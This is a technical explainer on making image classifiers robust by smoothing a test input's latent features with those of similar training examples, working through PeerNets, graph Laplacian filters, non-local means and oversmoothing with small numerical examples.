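# Smoothing a test input's latent representation with similar training examples, for robustness

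## Perturbed inputs, latent representations and graphs of examples

Smoothing a test input's latent representation defends a neural network at prediction time. The network computes internal features for an input that may carry noise or a deliberate distortion. A search then finds training examples with similar features, and the network averages their features into the input's before finishing the computation. Svoboda, Masci and colleagues (2018) built image classifiers this way in *PeerNets*. Another family of defences trains the network so that its output changes slowly across the whole input space, without correcting inputs individually.

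CIFAR is a standard collection of colour images 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Partway through the network, each pixel position in a CIFAR photograph has a feature vector, a list of numbers describing what the earlier layers found there. Svoboda and colleagues pick three pixels in one photograph and show, for each, the pixels in other images with the nearest feature vectors, along with each neighbour's weight. The network replaces the pixel's own vector with the weighted sum of its neighbours' vectors. To make the effect visible, they also applied the weights to raw pixels, which produced patchwork pictures made from other photographs. Tampering with a photograph changes its feature vectors but not those of the other images, so the weighted sum may be closer to the vector the untampered photograph would have had. It may not be, however, because the search for neighbours starts from the tampered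 features.

### Latent representations

A deep network is a chain of functions, called layers, that we can split at any point. Lassance, Bontonou and colleagues (2021), in *Graphs as Tools to Improve Deep Learning Methods*, write the network as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h covers the layers before the split and g those after it. The latent representation of an input x, which they call an "intermediate representation", is z = h(x). Near the end of an image classifier, z is usually a single vector for the whole image. In earlier layers, it is a feature map with one vector per pixel position.

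Ordinary training computes its loss only from the network's output. It does not explicitly require two almost identical images to have almost identical latent representations, and a change too small to see in the pixels can become a large change in the latent representation z. Denoising at inference computes z = h(x), forms a corrected version z̃ from z and the representations of the stored examples (the training examples kept available for this purpose), and returns g(z̃) instead of g(z). This leaves the trained weights unchanged but requires a search through the stored examples for every prediction.

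### Perturbations and attackers

*Graphs for deep learning representations*, Carlos Lassance's doctoral thesis (Rosar Kos Lassance, 2020), defines a corrupted input as one within a small distance ε of a genuine example. Several quite different kinds of input fit this definition.

Random noise adds an independent random number, typically drawn from a Gaussian distribution, to each pixel and does not depend on the network. Natural corruptions arise from how the image is captured, for example from a different lens or sensor, poor contrast or too much brightness. The benchmark the thesis uses for these has 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, which gives 75 altered versions of each test image. The term "small distance" applies only loosely to these corruptions, since brightening a photograph can change every pixel considerably and leave its content obvious.

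An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen to make the network err. The usual method runs the network on the input, computes the gradient of the error with respect to every pixel, and shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this once. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats it for a set number of steps and pulls the image back whenever it exceeds the permitted distance from the original. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted label. Researchers had expected noise to reduce a network's accuracy, but, as Svoboda and colleagues recall, they were surprised by how small a perturbation is enough when an attacker picks its direction.

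The permitted distance, called the perturbation budget (ε), means little without a norm and a pixel scale. A common budget for images is 8/255 in the L∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single colour value. On a scale from 0 to 1, this lets each value change by at most about 0.031. The L2 norm measures the total change, as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, so changing each by 8/255 gives an L2 change of about 1.74. The same ε therefore allows very different attacks under the two norms.

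Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model, including its parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only the outputs for inputs they submit. If a defence looks up stored examples, a white-box attacker should also have those examples and know the search procedure. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to get one particular wrong label, while in a non-targeted attack any change of label is enough.

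PeerNets reports its results as a fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes under the perturbation. This differs from the error rate. Suppose a network labels 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack changes 50 of the labels. The fooling rate is 50%, but accuracy under attack could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, depending on how many of the changed labels were wrong to begin with. A network that gave every image the same label would have a fooling rate of zero.

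### A graph whose nodes are examples

A graph here is a set of nodes joined by weighted edges. Image processing often uses graphs inside a single picture, where each pixel is a node and shares an edge with the pixels beside it. A neighbour graph joins separate examples. Each node is a whole image, or in PeerNets a pixel of one, and an edge joins two nodes with similar latent representations. These edges are not observed and have to be computed, and Rosar Kos Lassance sets out a simple procedure for doing so.

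The first step is to choose a similarity measure and apply it to every pair. A common choice is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from 0 to 1 when the features are never negative, as after a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. *The Emerging Field of Signal Processing on Graphs* (Shuman, Narang and colleagues, 2012) describes an alternative, a Gaussian weight of exp(−d²/2θ²) for two nodes at distance d, set to zero when d exceeds a threshold.

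Next, each node keeps only its K most similar neighbours. These links are not always mutual, because an image in a sparse region may have its closest match in a dense region, where that match has many closer neighbours. The procedure therefore makes the links symmetric, which leaves some nodes with more than K. The entry Aᵢⱼ of the adjacency matrix A is the weight of the edge between nodes i and j, or zero if there is no edge. A last step often rescales A so that nodes with many edges do not dominate.

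Each of these choices matters, and there is no rule for making them. When Rosar Kos Lassance clustered environmental sound recordings with such graphs, the best K was 30 with cosine similarity, 20 with covariance and 5 with a Gaussian kernel.

The choice of layer also affects the graph. The thesis builds three graphs from one small set of images, one each from the pixels, a middle layer and a layer near the end. By eye, the two latent graphs separate the classes better than the pixel graph, with fewer edges between images of different classes. Neighbours are looked up in latent space because raw pixels give many neighbours of the wrong class, and these contribute the wrong features.

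### Measuring smoothness

Any single feature, read off at every node, gives one number per node. Such a list of numbers is a graph signal, s. To measure how much it varies along the edges one uses the graph Laplacian, L = D − A, where D is the diagonal matrix of A's row sums. The smoothness measure is

sᵀLs = Σ Aᵢⱼ(sᵢ − sⱼ)²,

with the sum running over the edges, each counted once. (The version printed by Lassance and colleagues sums over all ordered pairs without the factor of one half that this requires, and so comes out twice as large.) A low value means a smooth signal. Rosar Kos Lassance remarks that "anti-smoothness" would have been the better name.

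A graph of three nodes is enough to see it work. Let T be a test image and P and Q two stored training images, with an edge of weight 1 from T to each and none between P and Q. In the order P, T, Q the Laplacian is

| | P | T | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| T | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Q | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose one latent feature is 1.2 for P, 0.8 for Q and 1.0 for the unperturbed test image T. Then sᵀLs = 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If an attacker perturbs T so that its feature drops to 0.1, sᵀLs rises to 1.1² + 0.7² = 1.70, about 21 times as large. If the edge to Q had a weight of only 0.5, its term would be halved and the total would be 1.455.

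The value depends on both the signal and the graph. Shuman and colleagues place one signal on three graphs with the same nodes but different edges, and obtain values of 0.14, 1.31 and 1.81.

The signal can also be a class label, such as 1 for every cat in the collection and 0 for everything else. Edges between two cats or two non-cats then contribute nothing, so sᵀLs is the total weight of the edges that join cats to non-cats. It is zero only if there are no such edges, so the same formula tests whether a neighbour graph keeps the classes separate.

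### Filters and graph convolution

Ordinary signal processing splits a sound into slow and fast oscillations. On a graph, the eigenvectors of L correspond to the oscillations and their eigenvalues λ to the frequencies. Leus, Marques and colleagues (2023) explain in *Graph Signal Processing* that this works because the smoothness measure of an eigenvector of length 1 equals its eigenvalue, so eigenvectors with larger λ vary more between neighbours.

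The three-node graph has three patterns. In (1, 1, 1), with λ = 0, all nodes have the same value. In (1, 0, −1), with λ = 1, the values fall steadily from one stored image through T to the other. In (1, −2, 1), with λ = 3, T has the opposite sign to both its neighbours. The unperturbed signal (1.2, 1.0, 0.8) is 1.0 times the first pattern plus 0.2 times the second, with none of the third. The perturbed signal (1.2, 0.1, 0.8) is 0.7 times the first, plus 0.2 times the second, plus 0.3 times the third.

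A graph filter multiplies each pattern by a factor that depends on its frequency, and a low-pass filter shrinks the high frequencies most. One standard low-pass filter finds a smooth signal f close to the observed signal s by minimising ‖f − s‖² + γ fᵀLf. Shuman and colleagues give the solution, which multiplies each pattern by 1/(1 + γλ). With γ = 1 the factors here are 1, 1/2 and 1/4, and the test image's feature rises from 0.1 to 0.55. A larger γ smooths more, but as γ grows all three values approach 0.7, which removes the real difference between P and Q along with the perturbation.

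They approach 0.7 and not 1.0 because the attack lowered the average over the graph from 1.0 to 0.7, and a filter that preserves the average cannot undo that. The attack also added the jagged third pattern, which the filter can remove. *Criteria-Aware Graph Filtering* (2025), a paper on recommender systems, states the usual premise of low-pass denoising, that noise is mostly at high frequencies. In this example, though, a third of the perturbation's squared size is at frequency zero. That share shrinks with more neighbours, because one altered value has less effect on an average over many values.

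Graph convolution does a similar job without computing eigenvectors. *Simple Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021) gives one layer, leaving out the nonlinear step that normally follows, as

H′ = S H Θ.

H has a row for each node and a column for each feature. Multiplying by the matrix S smooths H by replacing each row with a weighted combination of the rows for that node and its neighbours. Θ contains learned weights that recombine the features, as in an ordinary layer. *Interpreting and Unifying Graph Neural Networks with An Optimization Framework* (2021) connects this to the filter above, because one such step is the first-order approximation to minimising the same kind of objective, closeness plus smoothness.

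With S = I − L/3, where I is the identity matrix, and without Θ, the test image's new value on the three-node graph is the mean of its own value and its two neighbours', (1.2 + 0.1 + 0.8)/3 = 0.70. The same step would give 1.0 for the untouched image, so the gap due to the attack shrinks from 0.9 to 0.3. If the edges stay the same, one step multiplies the change at the test node by the weight that the node keeps for itself, which is one third here.

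| Signal | P | T | Q | sᵀLs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Perturbed | 1.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.70 |
| After the low-pass filter, γ = 1 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| After one convolution step, S = I − L/3 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| After averaging neighbours only | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.62 |

In the last row, nodes keep no weight on themselves. Each takes the mean of its neighbours, so the test image recovers 1.0 but both stored images receive its corrupted 0.1, and a second step would return the 0.1 to the test image. Graph convolutions normally prevent this by adding a self-loop, an edge from each node to itself. *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) analyses the effect of self-loops on the normalised Laplacian, which divides each weight by the square root of the product of the two nodes' row sums. Self-loops reduce its largest eigenvalue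 from 2 to about 1.5, and repeated steps then act as a low-pass filter. K steps draw on nodes up to K edges away.

A method that updates only the test image and holds the stored examples fixed avoids the exchange. It can discard the test image's own features, as PeerNets does. The perturbation can then affect the result only through which neighbours are chosen and how they are weighted.

### Attacks on the links themselves

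Most research on the robustness of graph neural networks addresses a different problem, classifying the nodes of a graph that is part of the data, such as a social network, a set of papers that cite each other, or a bank's customers and the payments between them. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes attackers who add or delete edges, alter the features of nodes, or insert fake nodes. A fraudster, for example, fakes connections to several customers with high credit scores. The attacker's budget is the number of edges and feature entries changed, because an edge either exists or does not and cannot move by 8/255. It is also hard to say when a change to a graph is imperceptible, whereas one can judge a change to a photograph by looking at it.

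With a neighbour graph of examples, the defender computes new links for each test input. An attacker at prediction time controls only that input's pixels and cannot change the stored images or the edges among them, unless the attacker tampered with the training data beforehand, which Jin and colleagues class separately as poisoning. Results about added and deleted edges therefore do not carry over directly, in either direction. But the test node's own edges depend on its latent representation, so an attacker who moves that representation far enough also changes which training images the network averages in.

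## Why averaging over neighbours removes noise, and when it removes the class

Suppose the search has already returned K stored examples for a test input. Let x be the input's latent representation, perturbation included, and let x₁, …, x_K be the representations of the stored examples, with weights w₁, …, w_K. The stored representations are clean and stay where they are. Denoising means choosing a new vector z that is close to x and also close to the neighbours, which we can write as minimising

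‖z − x‖² + λ Σ wₖ‖z − xₖ‖².

This is the "closeness plus smoothness" objective behind the low-pass filter, except that only the test input can move. The number λ sets how much the neighbours count. Setting the gradient, 2(z − x) + 2λ Σ wₖ(z − xₖ), to zero and collecting the terms in z gives

z = (x + λ Σ wₖxₖ) / (1 + λ Σ wₖ).

On the three-node graph, with two weights of 1 and λ = 1, this gives 0.70, the same value the test image had after one convolution step.

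From here on the weights sum to 1, and x̄ = Σ wₖxₖ is the neighbour average. The input's representation is x = c + δ, where c is the clean representation and δ is the change caused by the perturbation. If the neighbours stay the same, z contains δ/(1 + λ), so with λ = 4 one fifth of the perturbation remains. As λ grows, z approaches x̄. PeerNets works at this extreme, with learned weights.

The remaining error has two parts:

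z − c = δ/(1 + λ) + (x̄ − c) · λ/(1 + λ).

The first part is what is left of the perturbation. Averaging adds the second part, even when the input is unperturbed. If δ and x̄ − c are unrelated, the expected squared error is smallest when λ equals the mean of ‖δ‖² divided by the mean of ‖x̄ − c‖². A λ of 4 therefore suits perturbations about twice as long as the usual distance between a clean representation and its neighbour average. If the perturbation is shorter than about 0.8 times that distance, λ = 4 typically leaves z further from c than x was. The defender has to choose λ without knowing how strong the perturbation will be.

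The method therefore assumes that clean representations of a class lie close together, since otherwise x̄ − c is large. It also assumes that the perturbation moves x away from them, because if x moved to another place among them, the average would move with it. And it assumes that the neighbours found from the perturbed x still belong to the right class.

### Six stored points in a plane

Suppose class A has stored representations at (1, 0), (1.2, 0.1) and (0.8, −0.1), and class B has them at the same points with the first coordinate negated. We average over K = 3 neighbours with equal weights. Two test inputs from class A both have the clean representation (1, 0). A perturbation moves the first to (0.3, 0.6), and a somewhat larger perturbation moves the second to (−0.1, 0.6).

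| Perturbed input | Nearest stored points, with distances | Average | z with λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.6) | A (0.8, −0.1), 0.86; A (1, 0), 0.92; A (1.2, 0.1), 1.03 | (1, 0) | (0.86, 0.12) |
| (−0.1, 0.6) | B (−0.8, −0.1), 0.99; B (−1, 0), 1.08; A (0.8, −0.1), 1.14 | (−0.33, −0.07) | (−0.29, 0.07) |

Averaging restores the first input exactly. It sends the second deeper into class B, because two of its three neighbours are now from B.

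Whether this changes a prediction depends on the layers after the averaging. Suppose they assign class A whenever the first coordinate is positive. Then the averaging corrects nothing, because (0.3, 0.6) was already on the right side and (−0.1, 0.6) stays on the wrong one. No other input in this example changes sides either. If an input's first coordinate is positive, each point of A is nearer to the input than that point's mirror image in B is, so at least two of the three neighbours come from A and the average's first coordinate is also positive.

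Now suppose the later layers assign class A whenever the first coordinate exceeds the second. This rule also labels all six stored points correctly, but it puts (0.3, 0.6) in class B. Averaging moves the input to (1, 0), which the rule classifies correctly. This helps because the later layers respond to the second coordinate, which hardly varies among the stored examples. Averaging does not help an input whose representation is already closer to the examples of another class.

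Averaging also removes detail in this example. Unperturbed inputs at (1.2, 0.1) and (0.8, −0.1) have the same three neighbours, and with a large λ both end up at (1, 0). This does no harm if the task is to tell A from B, but if A is dogs and the first coordinate separates two breeds, no later layer can recover the breed. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review of attacks and defences, similarly warns that denoising feature maps may remove information the classifier needs. A smaller K or λ keeps more detail, but a smaller λ also keeps more of the perturbation, and a smaller K keeps more of the peculiarities of a single neighbour.

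### From image patches to neighbour search

Averaging over similar things, wherever they happen to be, is an idea from photograph restoration. A simple blur averages each pixel with the pixels around it, which works in flat areas and smears edges and texture. Buades, Coll and Morel (2005), in *A Non-Local Algorithm for Image Denoising*, proposed averaging over pixels whose surroundings look alike, even if they lie far apart in the picture. Their filter, non-local means, gives pixel j the weight

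w(i, j) = exp(−‖v(Nᵢ) − v(Nⱼ)‖² / h²) / Z(i)

when it restores pixel i. Here v(Nᵢ) is the list of grey values in a 7 × 7 patch around i, h sets how quickly the weight falls as patches differ, and Z(i) makes the weights sum to 1. The restored value is the weighted average of the pixels v(j). To save time, they searched only a 21 × 21 window around each pixel.

The method's mean squared error was 68 on one standard test picture and 292 on another. Four local filters had errors of 110 to 129 on the first picture and 365 to 507 on the second.

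Buades and colleagues also devised a test for lost detail that can be applied to latent representations. They filter an ordinary picture, without adding noise, and subtract the result from the original. If outlines are visible in the difference, the filter has removed part of the picture. For a neighbour lookup, the corresponding difference is c − x̄ on unperturbed inputs. If one can predict the label from that difference, the averaging discards information about the class.

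The filter provably converges to the expected value of a pixel given its surroundings as the image grows, provided that the image keeps supplying more patches similar to each one it contains. When the noise is independent of the image, no other estimate from the surroundings has a smaller mean squared error. But this kind of estimate can be poor for classification. If a representation could equally well have come from either of two classes, its expected clean value lies between them, where there may be no real examples.

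The search compares noisy patches, so why should it find the right ones? Buades and colleagues point out that independent noise adds the same amount to the expected squared distance between any two patches, which leaves the expected order of similarity unchanged. Hein and Maier (2006), in *Manifold Denoising*, also give the spread around that expectation. For two points x and y in d dimensions, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every coordinate of both, the noisy versions X and Y satisfy

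E‖X − Y‖² = ‖x − y‖² + 2dσ²,

Var‖X − Y‖² = 8σ²‖x − y‖² + 8dσ⁴.

One of their experiments has d = 200 and σ = 0.4, with clean points along one period of a sine wave. The largest squared distance between clean points on that curve is about 39.5. Noise adds 64 to every squared distance on average. For two points with the same clean position, the noisy squared distance has a standard deviation of about 6.4, so points whose clean positions are as much as 2.5 apart are hard to tell from points that coincide.

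A noisy test input is easier to place when the stored examples are clean. For two stored examples a and b,

‖c + δ − a‖² − ‖c + δ − b‖² = ‖c − a‖² − ‖c − b‖² − 2δ·(a − b).

The term ‖δ‖² occurs in both distances and cancels, so only the part of δ along the line between a and b can change which is nearer. In 512 dimensions, random noise typically has about one twenty-third of its length along any given line, but an attacker can try to put all of it there. If c coincides with a, a perturbation towards b of just over half the distance between them makes b nearer. The attacker controls δ only through the pixels, so the layers before the split determine how far the representation can move. Still, the argument that noise preserves the order of similarity applies to random noise and does not cover a perturbation chosen by an attacker.

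### Moving points back to a surface

Hein and Maier assume that real data lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with few dimensions inside a space with many. For handwritten digits, moving along the surface would change the writing style. Noise scatters the points off the surface, and their algorithm is designed to move them back.

It joins each point to its k nearest neighbours and replaces all the points X with (I + ½Δ)⁻¹X, where Δ = I − D⁻¹W is a normalised graph Laplacian and W holds the edge weights. It then rebuilds the graph from the moved points and repeats. As above, each round balances closeness to the current points against smoothness over the graph, but here every point moves and none is known to be clean.

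Their analysis, which they describe as rough, divides each step into two movements. One moves a point towards the nearest place on the surface, which removes noise. The other pulls the surface inwards wherever it bends, which also displaces clean points. Both effects appeared with the sine wave. Ten rounds with 25 neighbours clearly reduced the noise in 500 points, but also flattened the wave and shortened it at the ends, where points have neighbours on only one side. A lookup among clean examples has the same bias, because the average of several points on a bend lies inside the bend.

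Hein and Maier then ran the algorithm on images of all ten handwritten digits at once, without labels. They used 9,298 images from the USPS collection and 1,000 of each digit from MNIST. After 15 rounds, some images had turned into the wrong digit. These were unusual examples that lay closer to another digit than to their own, like the point (−0.1, 0.6), though no attacker had moved them. Hein and Maier expected that a distance measure that handled shifts and rotations better would solve part of the problem.

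They also tested the denoising as a preprocessing step for classification with few labels, on seven benchmark data sets. With 100 labelled points, the error fell from 38.9% to 16.1% on one data set, from 34.2% to 7.5% on another, and from 27.0% to 24.1% on a collection of texts. On the other four, the error changed little, falling on some and rising on others. For example, it fell from 6.2% to 5.3% on USPS but rose from 46.5% to 48.4% on BCI. The algorithm does not use labels, and they warn that it may lower accuracy if the boundary between classes does not run through a region with few points, so they chose the number of rounds by cross-validation. A defender can tune K and λ the same way on clean data, but that does not show how an attack changes the neighbours.

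### Denoising against mixing

*A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) examines how many neighbours can belong to the wrong class before averaging stops working. It uses a random graph of N nodes in two equal classes. Two nodes share an edge with probability p if they are in the same class and q if they are not, where p > q and both are large compared with log N/N. Each node has one feature, with Gaussian noise of variance σ² around its class mean, μ₁ or μ₂. The graph convolution takes the unweighted mean over a node's neighbours, with no nonlinear step.

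They separate two effects. Features within a class become more alike, which is the denoising effect. Features of different classes also become more alike, which is the mixing effect. After n convolutions the distance between the class means is approximately

((p − q)/(p + q))ⁿ (μ₂ − μ₁).

The variance within a class meanwhile falls to at most

(C / min{a, 2}) · σ² / (N(p + q))ⁿ, with a = Np/log N,

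where C depends on the largest number of steps considered. This upper bound holds with probability at least 1 − O(1/N). The variance can never go below σ²/N, however many steps one takes. The lowest possible classification error depends on half the distance between the means, divided by the standard deviation.

As a rule of thumb, one step of averaging helps when (1 − 2r)√K is greater than 1, where r is the share of the K neighbours that come from the other class. This is because averaging multiplies the distance between the class means by 1 − 2r and divides the standard deviation of the noise by about √K. With 3 neighbours, r must be below about 21%, with 10 below 34%, and with 25 below 40%. Wu and colleagues used means of 1 and 1.5 and a variance of 1 in their synthetic experiments, so even the best classifier is wrong on 40% of nodes without averaging. Averaging over 15 neighbours, a quarter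 of them from the wrong class, would reduce that to about 31%. If half were from the wrong class, the averaged features would carry no information about the class.

Each averaging step reduces the distance between the class means by the same factor, but the noise reduction stalls once further steps reach no new nodes. On a graph of N nodes, the harm from mixing the classes outweighs the benefit of reducing noise after at most O(log N/log log N) steps. Researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy oversmoothing. The ratio log N/log log N grows very slowly, and for a million nodes it is 5.3 with natural logarithms, or 7.7 with base-10 logarithms, which Wu and colleagues round to 8.

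One remedy is to mix a share α of each node's original feature back in at every step. A single step gives αx + (1 − α)x̄, which is the solution z above with α = 1/(1 + λ), so λ = 4 corresponds to α = 0.2. When p = 3q, this α preserves about a third of the distance between the means however many steps follow, whereas plain convolution halves the distance at each step. But mixing in the original feature also keeps some of the node's own noise, with a variance of order α²σ². Wu and colleagues found that plain convolution at its best depth was more accurate than this method on large graphs and on graphs with strongly separated classes.

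These results need care when applied to a lookup of stored examples. The random graph's edges do not depend on the noise in the features, but a lookup chooses neighbours by those noisy features, so r can rise with the perturbation. Also, clean stored examples have no noise, so averaging them smooths out their individual variation instead.

Liu, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *How Powerful is Implicit Denoising in Graph Neural Networks*, study how much noise survives the filter (I + λL̃)⁻¹, computed as a truncated series, where L̃ is a normalised Laplacian. They assume independent noise with mean zero and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, bounded model weights and a smooth loss. A connectivity factor τ measures how evenly the filter spreads its weights over the n nodes, from 1 when the weights are even to n when every node is isolated, and τ/n must go to zero as the graph grows. Their main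 theorem bounds the difference in loss on clean features between a model trained on noisy features and the best model for clean ones. The bound is a term that vanishes with training plus O(τ log n/n).

The proof relies on a lemma that the total squared noise over all nodes and features shrinks as n grows, which does not hold as stated. With Gaussian noise, each filtered entry has a variance of at most about τσ²/n, but the number of entries grows with n, so the expected total does not vanish. The bound on a single entry still holds: the probability that its noise exceeds t in size is at most 2·exp(−nt²/(2τσ²)). The ratio n/τ acts as an effective number of neighbours. It equals K for a node that averages K neighbours equally, but is only about 1.5 for weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so a lookup that puts nearly all its weight on one example gets little noise reduction from the others.

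How well averaging works depends heavily on whether neighbours share a class. When Liu and colleagues added strong noise to the features of a co-authorship graph, a network that ignored the edges reached 22.3% accuracy, a standard graph convolutional network 61.3%, and their own multi-step filter 87.1%. But on Wisconsin, a graph whose edges often join nodes of different classes, the network without edges reached 78.6% with almost no noise, and the standard graph network 48.0%. Two years later, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) added in *Graph Adversarial Diffusion Convolution* that nodes with few neighbours limit how much large noise the filter can remove, and that the filter gathers harmful information when an attacker has tampered with the edges.

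### Averaging within a single image

Averaging over positions in the test image's own feature map can also denoise features, without any stored examples. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie et al., 2018) adds blocks that do this at intermediate layers of image classifiers. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, each block contains a denoising operation, a 1 × 1 convolution that recombines the features at each position, and a skip connection that carries the original features past both. Xie and colleagues tried mean, median, bilateral and non-local means filters, and non-local means worked best.

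The neighbours in this method come from the perturbed image itself. If the perturbation changes each position's features at random, averaging over many positions cancels much of the change. But if an attacker shifts all positions by the same vector δ, any average whose weights sum to 1 also shifts by δ. Stored examples avoid this weakness because the attacker cannot alter them. However, averaging within the image requires no database and cannot bring in features from a photograph of something else.

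Xie and colleagues trained the averaging blocks together with the rest of the network on adversarial examples, so that the layers could adapt to the noise an attacker produces. According to the review, this combination achieved the best robustness reported at the time and reduced accuracy on unperturbed images only slightly. Those results reflect adversarial training as well as averaging, so they do not show what averaging would achieve in a network trained only on clean images.

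Later methods are designed to be more selective about what they remove. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes two that find the feature channels an attack affects most and suppress them for each input. Kim and colleagues objected that such channels may still hold useful information, and built a module that separates the fragile features and corrects them instead of discarding them. Averaging with a fixed λ instead keeps the same fraction of everything in x, whether it comes from the object or the attack.

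## PeerNets: a layer that rebuilds features from training images

Svoboda and colleagues' PeerNets average features in a peer regularization layer, which draws on training images called peers. Like non-local means, the layer looks up neighbours for each pixel position separately, but it takes them from other images and learns how to weight them.

Searching by pixel avoids a problem that the PeerNets paper attributes to earlier methods based on similarity between whole inputs. Shifting a photograph sideways should not change its label, but it can make the whole photograph look unlike its former neighbours. A search by pixel can still match a wheel with a wheel in a different part of another picture.

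### One pixel and its ten neighbours

At a given layer, an image's feature map is a matrix with n rows, one per pixel position, and d columns, one per feature. N peer images therefore supply N × n stored rows. For each row x of the test image, the layer finds the K stored rows with the smallest cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) to x. All the experiments use K = 10.

The search does not use position or labels. A row from the top left of the test image may match one from the bottom right of a peer, and all ten neighbours may come from the same peer. The search also does not use length, because cosine distance compares only directions, so a perturbation that doubled every feature of a pixel would leave its neighbours unchanged.

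The layer then scores each neighbour. The scoring function a takes the 2d numbers in x and xₖ together and returns a single number through a fully connected layer, which is a learned weighted sum plus a constant. The formula in the paper turns the scores into weights,

αₖ = LeakyReLU(exp(a(x, xₖ))) / Σⱼ LeakyReLU(exp(a(x, xⱼ))),

and the new row is x̃ = Σ αₖxₖ.

LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and multiplies negative ones by a small factor. Since exp(a) is positive whatever a is, LeakyReLU changes nothing here and we can drop it:

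αₖ = exp(a(x, xₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(a(x, xⱼ)).

This is the softmax function. Its weights are positive and sum to 1, so x̃ is a convex combination of the stored rows, and each feature of x̃ lies between the lowest and highest values of that feature among the ten neighbours.

If three neighbours have features (0.9, 0.2), (0.8, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.5), and scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, their weights are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and the new row is (0.81, 0.29). With these neighbours, no choice of weights could bring the first feature below 0.6 or above 0.9. The layer's output always stays within the range of the stored images' feature values, however strong the perturbation is.

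### How the input still affects the result

Since the test pixel x does not appear in the sum Σ αₖxₖ, it acts only through the choice of neighbours and their weights, and the weights may not depend on it either. If a is exactly a weighted sum plus a constant, we can write it as

a(x, xₖ) = u·x + v·xₖ + b.

The factor exp(u·x + b) then appears in every term of the softmax and cancels, leaving weights proportional to exp(v·xₖ). A stored row with a high v·xₖ therefore gets a high weight from every test pixel that selects it. The output changes only when the ten neighbours change, so the gradient through the layer is zero almost everywhere.

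Svoboda and colleagues report that their networks gave attacks reasonable gradients, so the code they ran probably departs from this reading. For example, it may apply the two functions in the opposite order. The graph attention network from which they adapted the layer applies LeakyReLU before the exponential, and in that order LeakyReLU does have an effect. Suppose v·xₖ is 1, 0.5 and 0 for the three neighbours above. If u·x + b is 1, all the sums are positive and the weights are again 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. If u·x + b is −2, all the sums are negative, and with a slope of 0.2 the weights become 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. The input can therefore make the weights more or less even, but it cannot change which neighbour has the largest weight. Between these two cases, the first feature of the new row moves only from 0.81 to 0.78.

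Another candidate is a path around the peer regularization layer. The PeerNets for colour images are residual networks, which have a skip connection around each block. If a skip connection also bypassed this layer, perturbed features would reach the classifier without any averaging. The written description of the architecture mentions no such connection.

Even without one, the choice of neighbours can carry much information about the input. *Two-Stage Peer-Regularized Feature Recombination for Arbitrary Image Style Transfer* (Svoboda, Anoosheh and colleagues, 2019) reused the attention formula to redraw photographs in a painter's style. The network splits each latent representation into a content part and a style part. For each pixel of the photograph, it finds the pixels of the painting with the nearest content features and forms a convex combination of their style features. It then matches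 pixels by style and averages their content features. Both parts of the final representation consist of the painting's features, but the picture still shows the photographed scene because the photograph determined which of the painting's pixels went where. An attacker who alters a classifier's input can exploit the same dependence.

### Training with the batch, testing with a random sample

During training, the images in each batch serve as one another's peers. The network learns its features and the scoring function together, so the earlier layers can adapt to having their features exchanged between images. With 64 features per pixel and one constant, the scoring function has just 129 learned numbers, of which only 64 matter because of the cancellation above.

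Because GPU memory was limited, Svoboda and colleagues trained PeerNets with smaller batches than the ordinary networks, using 64 images instead of 128 for the residual networks and 32 instead of 128 on handwritten digits. To keep the network from relying on these few peers, they used dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers to zero during training. They applied it at a rate of 0.2 to the table of distances before the neighbour search and at a rate of 0.5 to the attention scores before the softmax. A neighbour whose score is set to zero still has some weight, since exp(0) = 1, but that weight no longer depends on the neighbour's features.

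Small batches are a particular handicap on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. In a random batch of 64 images, more than half are the only image of their class. The layer can rebuild their features only from images of other classes, so the network loses accuracy unless it learns features that remain useful when rebuilt this way.

At test time, the peers come from the training set. Searching the whole set would take too much memory and computation, so the network draws N training images at random and connects each test image only to them, never to other test images. N is 50 for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, which each have ten classes, and 500 for CIFAR-100, which has 100, so each draw averages about five images per class. About 5% of draws on CIFAR-10 and about half of draws on CIFAR-100 miss at least one class entirely.

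The network repeats the procedure with M different sets and averages the results to reduce the influence of any single draw. The paper's formula averages the layer's output features over the M sets, but its description of the experiments mentions M complete forward passes, which would mean averaging at the end of the network. These methods are not equivalent because the layers in between are nonlinear. The paper also gives M = 10 for all the experiments, but its CIFAR-100 results come from five runs.

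Lassance and colleagues mention two drawbacks of PeerNets, longer training and an arbitrary choice of which training images to keep as peers. Random sampling removes the need to pick particular images, but someone must still decide how many to keep.

### Where the layers sit

LeNet-5 is a small convolutional network for handwritten digits. The PeerNets version, PR-LeNet-5, has a peer regularization layer after each of the two convolutional layers, before the pooling step that shrinks the feature map. Svoboda and colleagues also modified two residual networks, the 32-layer ResNet-32 for CIFAR-10 and the 110-layer ResNet-110 for CIFAR-100. In both, they put one peer regularization layer where the number of features per pixel changes for the last time, from 32 to 64, and another just before the classifier. They compared each modified network with the same network without these layers.

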